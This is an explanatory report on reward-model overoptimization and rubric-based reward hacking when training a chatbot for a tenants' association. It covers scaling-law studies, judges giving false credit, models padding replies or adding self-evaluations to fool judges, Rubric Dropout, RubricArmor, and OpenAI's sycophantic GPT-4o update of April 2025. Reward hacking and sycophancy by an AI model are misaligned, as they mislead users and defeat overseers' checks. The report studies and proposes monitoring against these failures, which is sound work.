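
Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, the curve fitted slightly better with log *d* in place of the *d* inside the brackets. Reward models with more parameters had a smaller β, and those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. An association of 30 people would struggle to supply that many comparisons, which is one reason its developer would use an LLM judge with a written definition instead.

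These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models belonged to the GPT-3 generation, and the fitted values are not a sound basis for deciding when to stop training a current chatbot. The gold score also came from a model, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment leaves out any gap between people's ratings and what they really want. For a community-defined value, that gap may be the largest source of error. The general shape of the results has held up better than the fitted values. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

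Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the picture. Their theory predicts that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. They varied *M* from 600 to 300,000, with a 70-billion-parameter model supplying the gold scores, and the best gain followed √(log *M*) closely. On this account, *K* should grow only as fast as log *M*, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more units of divergence. The experiment again involved no people. If human ratings behave similarly, though, a community that already has a working judge may get more from spending its next few hundred ratings on checking the trained model than on refining the judge.

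### Training on a rubric

When a developer trains a model on a rubric, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that a reply meets. The tenants' definition and CoVal's crowd-written criteria could both serve as rewards in this way. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what can go wrong, and it separates errors in applying a rubric from omissions in the rubric itself.

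Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was trained on about 12,500 medical prompts in some runs and 19,800 science prompts in others. Each prompt had its own rubric. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. At regular checkpoints, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same replies against the same rubrics. The panel's marks were not used in training.

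To find errors in applying the rubric, the team took the criteria the model had gained credit for since the previous checkpoint and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel on the untrained model, medical | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel on the untrained model, science | 76% | 92% |
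| New credit that the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credit that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training, nearly two thirds of the new credit that GPT-4o-mini awarded was for criteria the whole panel thought the model had not met, despite an agreement rate of 83% that many developers would accept. The score from GPT-4o-mini rose throughout training, but the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

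The judges made three kinds of error in roughly equal numbers: they gave full credit when a reply met only part of a criterion, credited content that the reply only implied, and accepted a related point in place of the one required. The tenants' judge might make the first kind by crediting a reply that expresses belief in what the member says but doesn't answer her. The stronger judge made the same kinds of error about a seventh as often. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite earlier work on adversarial gaming, in which models added long evaluations of their own replies to fool the judge.

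Using a stronger judge didn't solve the problem of omissions. When the panel compared replies from the original model and the one given medical training with that judge, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% without them. On 7-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality.

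One possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while under 9% rewarded correctness or the absence of something undesirable. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it can mislead or ramble. During training, the share of presence criteria that replies met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Replies grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

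This evidence is limited because each setting had a single training run and the link between the rubrics' content and the decline is only a correlation. The panel also consisted of models. The team compared its marking of individual criteria with that of human experts, but this doesn't validate its overall preferences. Still, the same panel gave both verdicts, so a difference between judges can't explain the reversal. With the stronger judge, the model's HealthBench score rose until training ended, so a developer who checked progress only against another set of rubrics would have seen nothing wrong.

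The tenants' definition is less vulnerable to training on the score in one respect, because two of its three conditions concern things a reply should not do. But it sets no limit on length, even though one member's original complaint was about long answers. A chatbot could answer the question asked, answer three related ones, leave the deadline until the ninth paragraph, and still meet every condition.

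### Rubric Dropout and RubricArmor

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the exploitation of rubrics as overfitting to one set of criteria. That suggests varying the criteria during training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Rubric Dropout* by randomly removing 30% to 50% of a prompt's criteria from the reward at each training step. All replies to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns nothing whenever that criterion is missing.

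The team trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored replies during training, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored replies to new prompts as a check. Without dropout, which removes some of the criteria at each step, the largest model's check score on science peaked near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600. With half the criteria removed, it fell 16.4 points. Dropout raised the average score over the last 200 steps from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. Removing similar criteria together did slightly better, but removing 60% of the criteria did worse than removing none.

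Dropout therefore prevented about a quarter of the decline in science. Stopping training at the peak would have helped more, since the score reached 67.5% even without dropout. Nearly every result comes from a single run on one family of models, and the check scores come from another model, which Yang and colleagues do not treat as ground truth. Dropout also can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote. It would do nothing for the tenants, because it always keeps at least three criteria and their definition has only three.

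*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a method that looks for gaps in a rubric before training starts. One model writes a reply that meets every criterion but is still bad, and another confirms that the flaw is serious. A third revises the rubric to catch the flaw, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. One rubric checked only that a reply named Paris as the capital of France, so a reply that also put Paris in Asia got full marks until the revision.

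The revised rubrics picked the better of two replies 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the next best method. Training on them gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three small models. The evidence that they reduce exploitation is indirect. The gains remained after adjusting for length and formatting, which training often inflates because they raise scores, but the main experiments didn't track whether true quality peaked and then fell during training. The method also takes many model calls per rubric, and a mistaken quality judge can make a rubric worse.

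When a community defines the value, its members should do the quality judge's job. A language model could write 30 replies that satisfy the tenants' definition in annoying ways, and members could mark the ones they find disrespectful. If they marked the reply that puts the deadline in its ninth paragraph, the association could add a condition about length before training begins.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

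A large company can miss this kind of failure even with extensive testing, as OpenAI did with an update to ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April, the company had judged the behaviour unacceptable and changed the model's system prompt. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

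OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

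The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec explicitly discourages it. OpenAI chose the good results over the testers' vague unease and released the update.

The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal the company had just added to training. If users rate flattery highly, a model that flatters more will score better in both training and the trial. The only warning came from people judging the model's behaviour as a whole.

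The case doesn't cleanly demonstrate over-optimization, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, made several changes at once, and published no measurements of sycophancy before and after the changes. But it does show how closely a failure can resemble the intended value. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI post from the same week, says the company had designed ChatGPT's personality to be "useful, supportive, and respectful of different values and experience", and that such qualities can have unintended side effects. The tenants' chatbot could fail in the same way if it learned to agree with members about the law.

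OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

### Monitoring during and after training

A developer who trains on a score for a community-defined value could monitor it as follows:

1. Before training, keep a copy of the original model, write down the rule for stopping, and decide who can enforce it.
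2. At regular intervals, generate replies to new questions with both the original and the current model.
3. Ask participants which reply fits the value better, without showing them the definition, the scores or which model wrote which reply.
4. Compare the trend in their judgments with the trend in the score, and apply the stopping rule.
5. Track several other measures that play no part in training.
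6. Repeat the validation whenever the model, the judge or the community changes.

Most questions should be randomly sampled, but participants should also see some of the highest-scoring replies. The original model is a natural minimum standard. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as a fall in true reward below that of the starting model or policy, and a blind comparison with the original model tests for this directly.

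The stopping rule has to allow for chance. Suppose the tenants make 200 comparisons at each check, or about seven per member, with these invented results:

| Check | Judge's average score | Members prefer the trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 60% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 66% |
| 3 | 6.6 | 63% |
| 4 | 6.8 | 51% |

Each percentage has a 95% margin of at least ±7 points, so the drop from 66% to 63% could easily be luck, but the fall to 51% is too large for that. A reasonable rule is to stop training once the judge's score has risen at two checks in a row without a rise in members' preference. The developer would then stop at check 4 and return to the version from check 2. That version's 66% is probably a little too high because it is the best of four results, so the association should collect new comparisons before quoting a figure.

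Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes replies with the rubric in view, and the developer compares the probability it assigns to those replies with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities, the more fully the model has learned the rubric. In their four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weak judge's score never indicated when to stop. The measure only tracks how well a model has learned the rubric, so it would miss whatever the rubric leaves out.

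The developer can also retrain the judge on new ratings. Gao and colleagues calculated that, in reinforcement learning, splitting the same amount of training into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd log *k* to the final gain. They assumed, without testing it, that α and β stay constant across rounds. Members would have to supply separate ratings for checking the judge.

For the tenants, the measures kept out of training might include reply length, the accuracy of legal information, how often the chatbot just refers people to a solicitor, and how often it agrees with a member who is wrong about the law. A measure stops being independent as soon as the developer adjusts training to improve it. If replies become too long and the developer adds a penalty for length, length becomes part of the training target, and the association needs another independent measure, such as how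 far down the reply the answer appears.

Re-validation is necessary when the chatbot or judge is replaced, or when the chatbot starts to handle a new subject. Members' views can also change, as people join and leave or as a wave of evictions makes them less patient with cheerful replies. To tell these causes apart, the association could have members rate the same 30 old replies every year. If the average ratings shift, the community's standard has probably changed, and members need to meet again about the definition. If the averages hold steady but the judge and the members increasingly disagree about new replies, the chatbot has probably changed in a way the judge doesn't detect. Individual ratings will vary from year to year anyway, so only a shift in the averages is informative.

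Some methods let a model revise its own rubric during training. Shan and Shao warn that this can make the criteria drift. A community can avoid this by approving each revision before the developer trains on it.
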